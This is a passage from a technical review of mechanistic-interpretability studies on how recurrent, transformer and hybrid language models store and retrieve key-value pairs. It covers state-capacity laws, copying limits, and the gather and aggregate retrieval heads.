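All these models, usually with one or two layers, learned a single artificial task, whereas a language model has to learn recall alongside everything else. Whether a model learns recall at all can also depend on its training data. When Boesch and Wee placed distracting tokens between four pairs and the query, three kinds of recurrent model scored no better than chance, even in sequences of 64 tokens. After they added more queries to the training data and varied the distance between the pairs and the query, five of ten runs of a left-to-right Gated DeltaNet with a convolution scored above 80%. A small model's failure may therefore reflect its training more than its architecture.

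The agreement with Mamba-130M suggests that the one-layer mechanism is not just a product of artificial data. It is less clear whether larger models use it, because other researchers have reported more transformer-like retrieval mechanisms in them. Arora and colleagues suggest that the two-layer solution to treecall may explain those reports. But their small models learned that solution only when the convolution was missing or covered a single token, and Mamba models trained on language normally have a convolution that covers more than one.

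## How a single Mamba layer stores and looks up pairs

The patching experiments on small models located the link between a key and its value in a single Mamba layer, but did not show how a fixed-size state keeps many such links separate. Koren and colleagues worked out a circuit that can keep them separate, compared it with the weights of trained models, and derived how many pairs a state of a given size can hold.

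They first stripped the layer down. Their simplified Mamba has no gate, timestep, nonlinearity or normalisation, and its state never decays. What remains is a short convolution over two positions and a linear recurrence:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + u_t B_t^\top, \qquad y_t = h_t C_t ,$$

where $u_t$ is the convolution's output. This is linear attention with a convolution in front of it.

### A dictionary with one-hot vectors

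In the ideal version of the circuit, every word has a one-hot vector, which is a list of zeros with a single 1 in that word's own place. The layer handles each token in four steps:

1. **Copy.** The input projection makes two copies of the token's vector.
2. **Shift.** The convolution leaves one copy in place and replaces the other with the previous token's vector, so the SSM receives both tokens together.
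3. **Write.** The layer uses the previous token as the key $B_t$ and adds the current token to the state under that key.
4. **Read.** The layer uses the current token as the query $C_t$ and outputs whatever the state holds under it.

With $x_t$ as the one-hot vector of token $t$, the output is

$$y_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} x_\tau \,(x_{\tau-1} \cdot x_t) .$$

The product in brackets is 1 if the token before position $\tau$ matches the current token, and 0 otherwise. The sum therefore returns the token that followed the current token earlier in the text.

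An example vocabulary has two keys, "A" and "B", and two values, "1" and "2". Their vectors are (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1), in that order. The text is "A 2 B 1", followed by the query "B".

- At "2", the previous token is "A", so the layer adds "2" to the column for "A".
- At the first "B", it adds "B" to the column for "2".
- At "1", it adds "1" to the column for "B".
- At the query, it adds "B" to the column for "1" and then reads the column for "B".

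The state now looks like this:

| | under A | under B | under 1 | under 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying this matrix by the query (0,1,0,0) returns the second column, (0,0,1,0), which represents "1". The two entries in the row for "B" are by-products of the text's order. They don't affect lookups in this task, because the query is never a value.

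In this circuit's implicit attention matrix, the query puts all its weight on the value's position, as it would in a transformer's induction head. Koren and colleagues found approximately the same pattern in trained models.

The dictionary can't replace an entry. If the text pairs "A" first with "2" and later with "1", the column for "A" holds both. When each key appeared with several values and the model had to give the latest, one-layer models did no better than guessing among that key's values. Two-layer models did much better. The second layer can write the difference between the new value and the old one, much as the delta rule does within a single layer.

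### Compressed codes and interference

A one-hot dictionary for 1,024 words needs a table of about a million entries. Exact lookup needs a table this large because the keys must be orthogonal (have inner products of zero) and, as *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) points out, at most $d$ keys with $d$ dimensions can be mutually orthogonal.

Nearly orthogonal codes are much cheaper. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that a linear map can squeeze $V$ one-hot vectors into $d$ dimensions and change every inner product by at most $\varepsilon$, as long as

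$$d \ge \frac{c \log V}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for some constant $c$. Random codes are enough to prove it. Two random codes of length one in 64 dimensions typically have an inner product, or overlap, of about 1/8 in size.

The realistic circuit compresses each value into a code of $D$ numbers, where $D$ is the width of the model, and each key into a code of $N$ numbers, where $N$ is the state size per channel. This shrinks the table from $V \times V$ to $D \times N$. Koren and colleagues call it a hash table because a key's code determines where its value is stored, although each value is spread across the whole table rather than in its own slot.

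The drawback is that stored pairs interfere with each other. Suppose "A" has the code (1, 0) and "B" has the code (0.28, 0.96), so their overlap is 0.28. Querying "B" then returns the value stored under "B" plus 0.28 times the value stored under "A". If the codes for "1" and "2" also overlap by 0.28, the right answer "1" scores 1 + 0.28 × 0.28 = 1.08, and "2" scores 0.28 + 0.28 = 0.56. The right answer still scores higher, but "2" would have scored zero with one-hot vectors.

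### Why capacity depends on state size times width

When a layer stores many pairs, most of the interference comes from pairs unrelated to both the query and the word being scored. Each of these pairs adds a key overlap times a value overlap. The overlaps are typically about $1/\sqrt{N}$ and $1/\sqrt{D}$ in size, so their product is about $1/\sqrt{ND}$.

For $N = 16$ and $D = 64$, one unrelated pair adds about 1/32. If 16 such pairs all pushed in the same direction, they would add 1/2. But their signs are random and they mostly cancel, so the total is typically $\sqrt{16}/32$, or 1/8. In general, the variance of this noise is $N_f/ND$, where $N_f$ is the number of pairs. The queried pair itself adds a little more, because its value's code overlaps with the codes of other words. This has a variance of $1/D$, which brings the total to

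$$\sigma^2 = \frac{N_f + N}{ND} .$$

The right word has an average score of 1, and it must beat every other word in the vocabulary. The largest of $V$ random scores with this variance is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log V}$ (with the natural logarithm). The right word therefore usually wins only if $1/\sigma$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\log V}$. When there are many more pairs than $N$, this means

$$ND > 2 N_f \log V .$$

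The product of state size and width that the layer needs doubles when the number of pairs doubles, but rises by only 10% when the vocabulary doubles from 1,024 to 2,048 words.

Every recurrent model faces a requirement of this general form. Sixteen values, each drawn from 512 possibilities, carry 144 bits of information, and the state has to hold nearly all of them to answer every possible query. The circuit uses far more than this lower bound. With $N = 16$ and $D = 32$, the simplified layer's state has 1,024 numbers (the convolution's two copies double the width), or 16,384 bits at 16 bits each. The two limits grow in the same way but differ by a factor of about 100 here, so a more efficient way of writing and reading could in principle store far more.

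A linear readout seems to need the logarithm, though. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) proves that a large linear memory with only a constant number of parameters per pair cannot pick out the top answer.

### Predicted recall at two model sizes

The same reasoning gives a probability of recall. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then

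$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{a N_f + N}} - \sqrt{2\log V}\right) .$$

The constant $a$ is 1 when there is one query. With several queries it is about 5/4, because the random filler between them sometimes puts a value after a key, creating accidental pairs.

With 16 pairs, several queries, $N = 16$ and $D = 32$, the first square root is $\sqrt{512/36} = 3.77$. For $V$ = 1,024, the second is 3.72. The difference is 0.05, which gives a predicted recall of 52%. Doubling the width $D$ to 64 raises the first square root to $\sqrt{1024/36} = 5.33$ and predicted recall to 95%.

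| Task and model | $a$ | $N=16$, $D=32$ | $N=16$, $D=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query, simplified Mamba | 1 | 61% | 97% |
| Several queries, simplified Mamba | 5/4 | 52% | 95% |
| Several queries, full Mamba | 5/8 | 76% | 99% |

These predictions are sensitive to an approximation. A more exact expression in the same derivation gives about 3.1 standard deviations, instead of 3.72, for the typical largest of 1,024 random scores, which would raise the 52% prediction to 74%. The formula therefore predicts how recall changes with size better than it predicts the exact score of a borderline model.

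### Checking the circuit in trained models

Koren and colleagues first removed parts of a one-layer Mamba one after another, retraining it each time on 16 pairs. Accuracy stayed at 100% after they removed the state's decay, the gate and the SiLU, and cut the convolution from four positions to two. It fell to 6%, about one in 16, when they then removed the convolution entirely. The model could apparently still identify which values had appeared but not which key each belonged to.

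The learned weights are hard to compare directly with the designed ones because very different-looking weights can compute the same thing. For example, one matrix may rotate all the vectors and the next rotate them back. The researchers therefore multiplied the matrices along each route through the layer, which cancels such rotations. One product describes how the layer compares a query with what it has stored, and the other describes what it outputs after a match.

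If the layer uses this circuit, the comparison should involve only the current token at the query and the previous token at the stored position, and the output should involve only the current token at the stored position. In simplified models trained on recall, the other parts of both products were close to zero. This is stronger evidence than a similar pattern in a full Mamba would be, because the two products fully determine the simplified model's output.

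The nonzero parts differed from the plain design in that the models had learned to put keys and values in separate, orthogonal sets of directions. As a result, by-products such as "B" stored under "2" add no noise. With random codes and no such separation, the constant $a$ would be 2 for one query and about 3 for several.

The third check was to decompress a trained model's state. The raw numbers looked random, but after the researchers mapped both sides of the table back to the vocabulary, the entries for the pairs in the text stood out. If each key had its own column in the state, mapping back the value side alone would have been enough.

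### How far the law holds

Full Mamba models showed the same trade-off between $N$ and $D$, and their scores fell on the same curve once the researchers halved the constant to 5/8, a value they chose to fit the data. The full model may use the same circuit with less noise, but the researchers inspected the weights only of the simplified models, and matching scores can't establish this. For every model size, they reported the best of three to five training runs, so the law describes what a layer can learn to store, not what a typical run achieves.

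In simplified models with several layers, accuracy depended only on the total state size. It was about 38% whether the 12 numbers of state per channel were all in one layer or split among two, three or four. Mamba-2's heads, by contrast, add no capacity in the derivation because they share keys and queries.

The formula fits less well at larger scales. With vocabularies of up to 50,000 words and texts of up to 4,000 tokens, growing the vocabulary hurt recall 1.2 to 1.6 times as steeply as the formula predicts. Pretrained Mamba-2 models of 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters also recalled fewer pairs correctly as the list grew. The largest model did best, but among the smaller ones, larger models did not consistently do better.

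A separate group, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), tested the law on linear attention and DeltaNet in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*. With a vocabulary of 8,192, a layer could retrieve about one pair for every 32 numbers of state. Linear attention needed 36 numbers per pair when the vocabulary was 32,768, very close to the 37 that logarithmic growth would predict. Changing the number of parameters while keeping the state the same size made little difference.

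They also used the ratio to predict that one layer of their language models, which have about 340 million parameters, could retrieve roughly 3,600 pairs. When trained directly on 4,096 pairs, a DeltaNet layer of that size retrieved 3,442 and a linear-attention layer retrieved 3,018.

### A reason for the one-position shift

The circuit also suggests why Mamba moves tokens one position forward. A key is of little use to the SSM at its own position because its value has not arrived yet. One position later, the SSM receives both and can store them together.

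Layer 39 of mamba-370m moves names forward in the same way, although the comma after "Isaac" is not a value needed later in the sentence. Perhaps training on text teaches such a layer to treat every token, including names, as a possible key for whatever comes next, but nobody has tested this.

The circuit also does not explain why Mamba-130M stores a repeated pair with an extra delay. This delay could not have appeared in the trained models whose weights Koren and colleagues inspected, because those models' convolutions covered only two positions.

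### The limit on copying

To copy a whole string, a model must remember everything it has read. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that no model with a fixed-size state can copy arbitrarily long random strings. Once the model has finished reading, its output depends only on its state. If two different strings lead to the same state, they also produce the same output, so at least one of the copies is wrong.

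There are 1,024 ten-letter strings in a two-letter alphabet, but an 8-bit state has only 256 configurations, so a model with that state can copy at most a quarter of the strings correctly. For an alphabet of $V$ letters, strings of length $L$ and a state of $m$ bits, the share it can copy is at most $2^m / V^L$. The state must therefore grow in proportion to the length of the string. The proof holds however the model updates its state and however many parameters it has. It assumes random strings, and ordinary text takes less memory because much of it is predictable.

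In experiments with models of about 160 million parameters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as transformers to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. When the models were trained on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately beyond that length, while the best transformer was nearly perfect at 1,000 letters.

Among pretrained models, a Pythia transformer with 410 million parameters also beat a Mamba with 2.8 billion at looking up one number in a phone book of at least 70 entries.

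Two tasks give direct evidence that memory limits Mamba. In both, the model had to find a short sequence in a string and give the tokens that followed it. Mamba failed on strings longer than those in training when the sequence to look for came after the string. It was perfect at every length tested when the sequence came first, which let it ignore everything that didn't match.

Yet the theorem can't explain the failure just beyond 50 letters. The Mamba in that experiment had 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and 32 numbers of state per channel, or about 1.6 million numbers in total. A string of 1,000 random letters carries only about 4,700 bits. The model had far more room than it needed but had not learned a way to use it that worked for longer strings.

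### How a transformer escapes the limit

A transformer's stored keys and values grow with the text, so the limit on a fixed state does not apply to it. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a transformer that copies a string using an extended form of induction. Its first layer records the preceding $n$ tokens at each position. Its second layer finds the position where those tokens match the last $n$ tokens of the copy so far, and outputs the token stored there. With $n = 1$, this is the ordinary induction circuit. The method fails when the same run of $n$ tokens occurs twice in the string. In line with this, a trained transformer began to make more errors when the researchers inserted repeats of five or more tokens.

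Softmax gives attention a second advantage. In Mamba's circuit, a key that overlaps with the query by 1/8 contributes 1/8 of its value. If attention multiplies its scores by 10 before the softmax, the same key gets about 1/6,300 of the weight of an exact match. Thousands of wrong keys then cause little interference, and the multiplier needs to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), gated linear attention needed a larger state as the number of pairs grew, while softmax attention averaged at least 99.9% in every test.

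The growing memory is a real cost, but the counting argument shows that copying random strings can't be done with much less.

### Unused capacity

Changing the initial weights can close part of the gap without enlarging the state. Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, suspected that Mamba copies poorly partly because it is hard to train. They set its initial weights so that the state hardly decays and queries resemble the keys they should match, as in the recall circuit above. Within a few hundred steps, a four-layer Mamba learned to copy, with reasonable accuracy, strings twice as long as those it was trained on. Earlier work had needed tens of thousands of steps.

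Lindqvist and Orvieto saw a similar effect in a pretrained DeltaNet language model. They gave it a 4,096-token passage twice in a row and measured how often it correctly predicted the next token in the second copy. It was right about 50% of the time, hardly better than without the first copy. After fine-tuning on copying, its accuracy rose to 99.8% with the same state size, but its accuracy on text it had not seen in the prompt fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

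They suggest that ordinary text gives a model too few examples of recall to train it well. By their count, only 1.7% of tokens complete a rare word pair that has already appeared in the same passage. A recurrent language model that fails at recall may therefore have room in its state for the answer but no well-trained circuit for storing it.

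## Retrieval heads in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, looked for retrieval circuits in much larger models. They argue that transformers and recurrent models retrieve information from a prompt in the same two steps, and that recurrent models lag because a few heads perform these steps poorly.

The main test was MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which a model answers with a letter from A to D. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) had found that pure state-space models held the same knowledge as a transformer but needed much more training to handle this format, apparently because they had difficulty choosing the letter.

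### Gathering and aggregating

One MMLU question asks for the central node of a wireless network. Its options, each on its own line, are "A. WPA", "B. Access Point", "C. WAP" and "D. Access Port". According to Bick and colleagues, a model answers in two steps:

1. **Gather.** At the newline that ends each option, a gather head attends to that option's tokens and writes a summary of them into the residual stream. The newline after "Access Point" now carries information about both the letter and the text.
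2. **Aggregate.** At the prompt's last token, an aggregate head in a later layer attends to the four newlines. It gives most weight to the second one and retrieves the letter "B".

Lieberum and colleagues had already described both kinds of head in a transformer, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, in 2023. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) also treats the newline as the natural token to represent an option, and *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) found that only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer noticeably promote any answer letter. Bick and colleagues added the claims that these heads also do retrieval outside multiple-choice questions and that recurrent models have them too.

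Like induction, the mechanism first combines related tokens and later looks up the result. But a gather head can summarise a segment of many tokens, while the previous-token head used in induction looks back only one position.

### Two heads in a pruned Llama

The clearest evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer with 32 layers of 32 heads. The search had four steps:

1. Remove layers one after another, starting from the end. Scores on six other benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge, fell steadily. MMLU held up until the removal of layer 17 (counting from zero), when it dropped sharply.
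2. Keep layers 0 to 17 as a pruned model, and remove each of its layers in turn. Removing layer 16 or layer 17 badly hurt MMLU but barely changed the knowledge scores.
3. Zero the heads in these two layers one at a time to find the critical ones.
4. Remove all the other heads in the two layers, and then the critical ones.

The pruned model scored 66.3% on MMLU with only head 22 left in layer 16 and only head 24 left in layer 17. Removing head 22, the gather head, lowered the score to 24.4%, and removing head 24, the aggregate head, lowered it to 25.6%. Guessing would give 25%.

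The pruned model averaged only 39% on the knowledge benchmarks, where guessing would give about 33%. Bick and colleagues conclude that a model can do well on MMLU with limited knowledge. This is doubtful, because choosing the right letter still depends on knowledge of which option is right. The low scores more likely arose because the knowledge benchmarks score the probability of whole answers, and pruning removed the layers that turn stored knowledge into predictions of text. Because the knowledge scores had little room to fall, their stability after the head removals is weak evidence that the two heads only do retrieval.

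The full model provides a better check. Disabling 20 of its retrieval heads lowered MMLU from 68.1% to 38.1% and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.3% to 9.4%. The average score on knowledge tasks fell only from 68.5% to 64.8%. The effect also depended on question format. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, disabling the same heads lowered the score by 7.6 points in the regular version and 35 points in a conversational version.

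Disabling ten heads, however, lowered the MMLU score only to 61.9%. Retrieval in the full model therefore depends on a small share of its 1,024 heads, but the collapse after removing a single head occurred in the pruned model.

### Looking up words in a dictionary

To test retrieval without any need for knowledge, Bick and colleagues gave the full Llama a made-up dictionary with entries such as "scallops:84" and asked for the value of one word. They tried 55 dictionary sizes, with 1,000 prompts for each. With 20 entries, the results were:

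| Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intact | 85.6% |
| Gather head removed | 76% |
| Aggregate head removed | 62% |

The aggregate head mattered more as the dictionary grew. Since the researchers had found both heads on MMLU, this result is good evidence that the heads do more than choose answer letters. The losses are partial, so other heads must also contribute, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit.

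The prompt also affects how concentrated retrieval looks. When the prompt ended without a space, so that the model had to score an unnatural continuation such as "is84", the effects of single heads were clear in dictionaries of 20 to 30 entries. When it ended with a space, similar effects appeared only in much longer dictionaries. Bick and colleagues suggest that the model spreads retrieval over more heads when the continuation is natural.

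Their list of the 50 most important heads in Llama-3.1-8B, ranked by this test, may belong to a different model. It omits head 24 of layer 17, although an accuracy of 62% should place that head near the top. Every head on the list is numbered below 24, while the model's heads are numbered 0 to 31, and many of the top entries also appear in the list for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

### The same search in recurrent models

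Bick and colleagues repeated the pruning on two recurrent models. Llamba-8B uses Mamba-2 heads, while the smallest units in Falcon-Mamba-7B are channels, with 8,192 in each layer. The table gives the pruned models' MMLU accuracy after the researchers removed all other units from the two critical layers.

| Model | Gather units | Aggregate units | Both kept | Gather removed | Aggregate removed | Both removed |
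|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 head | 1 head | 66.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Llamba-8B | 1 head | 2 heads | 58.9% | 42.2% | 38.0% | 29.8% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 channels | 4 channels | 52.3% | 35.9% | 39.4% | 25.0% |

The results confirm that a few units matter greatly in recurrent models, but they do not show the strict sequence of steps found in Llama. If the aggregate units could use only what the gather units had written, removing either group would do as much damage as removing both, as it does in Llama. In Llamba and Falcon-Mamba, removing one group leaves 38% to 53% of the above-chance accuracy, so some of the information must reach the answer by another route. The paper's claim that removing one or two critical heads brings every model close to guessing is therefore too strong.

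Bick and colleagues also argue that recurrent models need more aggregate heads because each one is weaker. Llama's single aggregate head preserved 98% of the pruned model's MMLU score. Llamba needed two heads to preserve 95%, and Falcon-Mamba needed four channels to preserve 86%. But these counts alone can't show that recurrent layers are worse at aggregating, because the units differ in size. An attention head in Llama outputs 128 numbers per token, while a Mamba channel outputs one.

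A second argument for redundancy is that Llamba degrades slowly as heads are disabled. Disabling 30 of its retrieval heads lowered its MMLU score only from 60.7% to 58.1%. However, the researchers chose these heads by their ranking on the dictionary test, and none of the three heads that were critical for MMLU in the pruned Llamba ranks in the top 50. MMLU may have held up because the heads it depends on were still active. It is also unclear whether the same heads serve both the dictionary test and MMLU in Llamba, as they do in Llama.

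The implicit attention matrices are more direct evidence of a weakness in the recurrent models. Llama's heads have sharp patterns, but the recurrent models' gather heads often pick up tokens from outside the option, and their aggregate heads spread their weight to tokens next to the newlines. One would expect this without a softmax to suppress near matches.

### The masking test

Bick and colleagues tested whether gathering and aggregating are enough by restricting the remaining heads in the pruned models. Gather heads could move information only within an option, to its final token, and aggregate heads could read only those final tokens. If the heads had relied on anything else, accuracy should have dropped.

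The paper reports that all three models kept the same MMLU accuracy as their unmodified counterparts. This can't be literally true if the percentages above are right, because removing the other heads had already lowered Falcon-Mamba's pruned score by 14%, from about 61% to 52%, and adding a mask should not reverse that drop. The claim is nearly right for Llama and fairly close for Llamba. It would make sense for Falcon-Mamba if it meant that the mask did not lower accuracy further, but the paper gives no separate scores for the masked models.

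Even on that reading, the test shows only that the proposed pattern is sufficient in the last two layers, given what the earlier layers have done. The earlier layers were all intact and unmasked, so they could have gathered information before the two tested layers did. In Falcon-Mamba, the short convolution can also carry information across the edge of an option before the SSM's mask applies.

### Adding and removing attention

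Two further experiments changed the amount of attention in a model. In the first, the researchers built a version of Llamba by distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. They trained each recurrent layer separately to reproduce the output of the corresponding Llama layer, then assembled the layers without training them together. This model scored 64% on the knowledge benchmarks, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%.

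They then put back one original Llama layer at a time. Restoring most layers made little difference or lowered the score, but restoring layer 17 raised MMLU from 33% to 50%. Restoring only head 24 of that layer raised it to 44%, and adding head 27 raised it to 50%, so these two attention heads closed half of the gap.

This locates the assembled model's failure precisely, but it does not prove that a recurrent layer can't do the job. The ordinary Llamba-8B, whose layers were trained together, reaches 60.7% on MMLU without attention. Training each layer only to match its teacher's average output may give too little weight to a head that matters on a few tokens.

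The second experiment used Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with about six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads at the last token only, so the heads could still gather information at earlier positions. The knowledge score stayed at about 70%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, which left a quarter of its original margin over guessing.

Zamba2 therefore needs attention for aggregation. The experiment left the recurrent layers untouched, so it can't show that they contribute nothing. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, found a similar dependence in RecurrentGemma and Jamba. Removing all attention from these models reduced retrieval of a hidden fact to 0%, and Jamba's MMLU score fell by about 42 points. But Kale and colleagues found that recurrent layers in some hybrids can retrieve from their own memory.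 Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, also found that recurrent layers prepare the query for attention, a step with no counterpart in gather-and-aggregate.

Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) used this finding to design a hybrid model in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*. They ranked the 512 attention heads of a one-billion-parameter Llama by how much removing each one reduced performance on dictionary lookup, then kept the top ten and replaced the rest with recurrent heads. The hybrid recovered 95% of the original's average score on retrieval-heavy tasks, compared with 49% with no attention heads. One evenly spaced arrangement with 128 attention heads recovered only 89%, so the choice of heads mattered as well as the number.

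In a version with 20 attention heads, however, five of the 492 recurrent heads were also critical, and removing one of them lowered dictionary accuracy to 1.6%.

### Inherited or independent

The three models in the main comparison do not provide three independent results. *Llamba* (2025) describes an architecture designed for distillation from Llama. Llamba-8B has the same number of layers as Llama-3.1-8B and uses its tokenizer, and it learned from it through a method called MOHAWK. The 2026 paper by Bick and colleagues describes MOHAWK's first stage, which adjusts each student layer to minimise

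$$\left\| M_{\text{teacher}} - M_{\text{student}} \right\|_F .$$

$M_{\text{teacher}}$ is the attention matrix and $M_{\text{student}}$ is the implicit attention matrix of the recurrent layer. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The method therefore directly trains the student to move information between the same tokens as the teacher.

It is not surprising, then, that the critical layers in Llamba are 16 and 17, as in Llama. The critical heads within those layers are numbered differently, so they need not be copies of particular Llama heads. Llamba shows that a recurrent model can learn an approximation of this mechanism from a transformer, but it can't show that a recurrent model would develop the mechanism by itself.

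Falcon-Mamba is the independent case, because it had no transformer teacher. Its critical layers are 35 and 36 of 64, also near the middle. Its evidence is the weakest of the three, because it has the lowest preserved score and keeps substantial accuracy when either step is removed. The claim that recurrent models develop a shared mechanism independently therefore depends mostly on eight channels in one model. Bick and colleagues also acknowledge that the two steps need not be in neighbouring layers. When they aren't, pruning can miss them, and activation patching would be a better tool.

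### Why recurrent heads fall short

Bick and colleagues attribute the weakness of recurrent heads to the fixed-size state, but *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) suggests that this is at most part of the reason. In its test, two Mamba-2 models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, read the name of the person to look up before they read a phone book. They needed to remember only that person's number, but their accuracy still fell as the phone book got longer.

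Writing the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long lists. The researchers then copied the timesteps of the ten digits in that entry from the marked prompt into the unmarked one. This alone raised accuracy nearly to the level of the marked prompt, and the reverse swap removed the benefit. (A larger timestep makes the layer write more of a token into its state.)

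Without the marker, the vectors at an entry's last digit didn't clearly show whether that entry was the one to remember until nearly ten layers in, and the timesteps reflected this only several layers later. By then, some of the layers that needed to store the number had already processed it. Yarden and colleagues conclude that Mamba's retrieval fails partly because this information arrives too late in the network.

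This may apply to MMLU too, since the question comes before the options and a recurrent model could in principle evaluate each option while processing it. Four short options are also unlikely to fill the state of a model this size. But nobody has tested the timing explanation on the gather and aggregate heads.

### The dispute with the toy-model results

Bick and colleagues argued that both architectures share a mechanism. Around the same time, Arora and colleagues reported different mechanisms in small models trained on associative recall. The transformers used induction across two layers, while Mamba used direct retrieval in a single layer.

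Bick and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in experimental set-up. Arora and colleagues trained shallow models on artificial tasks, while Bick and colleagues studied pretrained language models on ordinary benchmarks. On this view, small models can show what an architecture is able to do, but not necessarily what it does after training on text.

In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Arora and colleagues also count what happens inside a single Mamba layer as induction, which brings the two groups' accounts closer. Both therefore describe a step that combines information and a later step that retrieves it, but they still disagree on whether these steps take place in one layer or two.

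Arora and colleagues found a two-layer solution in Mamba without a convolution, but this does not explain Falcon-Mamba well, whose convolution is intact. Bick and colleagues' explanation is also incomplete, because Mamba-130M is a pretrained language model, and *Towards Universality* traced its induction on random repeated tokens mostly to a single layer.

The task may matter more than whether the model is a toy. In associative recall, a key and its value are adjacent, so both fit inside the convolution's four-token window. An MMLU option is often longer, so the SSM would have to summarise it, and a later layer would then have to read the summary. However, small Mamba models with a convolution mostly used one layer even on the tree task, where the distances vary. Model size could also matter, since Falcon-Mamba is about 50 times as large as Mamba-130M. Running the same patching experiment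 on Falcon-Mamba with both single-token pairs and long options would help separate these explanations, but neither group has done so.

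## Retrieval in models that mix recurrent and attention layers

Other hybrid models also depend on their few attention layers for retrieval, as Zamba2 does. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) converted two transformers with 3 billion parameters into hybrids that kept anywhere from one attention layer to all but one. Scores on RULER, a test of long-context retrieval, rose steadily with the number of attention layers. Commonsense scores were close to the original models' with only one attention layer.

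Michalak and Abreu went further and concluded that the recurrent layers of hybrids contribute nothing to retrieval, but their experiment, like the Zamba2 experiment, disabled only attention. Zeng and colleagues intervened on the recurrent layers and found that these layers build the query that an attention layer uses to look up the answer.

### A dictionary with eight entries

Each prompt contains eight key-value pairs, such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood", a request for the value of one key, and the start of the answer. After "The value of mango is", the next token should be "wood". All keys and values are single tokens. Two other formats write the pairs as a bulleted list or put each value before its key. An answer is correct only if it is the model's highest-ranked token from its whole vocabulary.

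The four main models come from two independently trained families. Qwen3.5 (0.8 and 9 billion parameters) has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. Granite 4.0-H (1 and 7 billion parameters) has 36 Mamba-2 layers and four attention layers. All four models score at least 99% in the first format.

Zeng and colleagues treat each run of consecutive recurrent layers as a block. Qwen3.5-9B has eight blocks of three layers, each followed by an attention layer. With blocks and layers numbered from zero, the proposed circuit has three stages:

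1. **Encode.** Block 0 preserves the identity of each token in the dictionary.
2. **Address.** Block 4 (layers 16 to 18) writes a vector at the last token that specifies which entry to look up.
3. **Read.** Attention layer 19, called the reader, forms its query from this vector, finds the matching entry and retrieves the value.

To locate the reader, they cut the model off after each layer in turn and fed the residual stream straight into the output step. Here they checked only which of the eight dictionary values scored highest. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is the full model's accuracy, retrieval stayed at 0 until the model included layer 19, then jumped to 0.67. Scores on knowledge benchmarks rose gradually. With 24 of its 32 layers, the model kept 94% of its retrieval score but only 47% of its knowledge score.

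Truncating a model only roughly locates where retrieval happens, because the truncated model may already hold the answer in a form that the output step can't decode. Truncation also leaves every layer below the cut intact, so it can't show what the recurrent blocks do.

### Removing and transplanting blocks

Zeng and colleagues tested the blocks with two interventions. Removal sets the output of a block's recurrent layers to zero at every position but keeps the MLPs. A transplant is activation patching between two prompts with the same dictionary but different queried keys. It copies the block's output at the last token from one prompt (the donor) into the other (the host). If the model then gives the donor's answer, the copied output determines which entry the model looks up.

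In Qwen3.5-9B, transplanting the Address block's output at the last token redirected 99% of answers. Transplanting it at the dictionary's positions instead redirected none, and transplanting any other block also redirected none.

Removing the Address block left accuracy at 100%, although the reader's attention on the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. The model's preference for the right answer over an alternative also fell by about half, from 23.8 to 11.6 logits. But two later attention layers, 23 and 27, still found the entry.

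The two results are compatible because the recurrent blocks after the Address block also carry a weak signal about which key the question names. After a removal, there is no stronger signal, so the later attention layers can use the weak one to find the right entry. After a transplant, the Address block supplies a strong signal for the wrong entry, and all three attention layers use that signal instead.

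The smaller models have less backup. Removing the Address block lowered accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to 0% in Granite-1B.

A search through single layers, rather than whole blocks, would have missed the Address block in both Qwen models, where transplanting any one of its layers redirected no answers. In Granite-1B, transplanting one layer alone redirected 93% of answers.

### What the Encode block contributes

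Removing block 0 lowered accuracy to 1%, and removing just its first layer lowered it to 5%. This is weak evidence that the block has a special role in retrieval, because removing its token mixing also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 1,059. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports similar damage in Qwen3.5-0.8B from removing six random layers at a time. Perplexity averaged about 350 in the four trials that kept layer 0 and reached 204,370 in the one that removed it.

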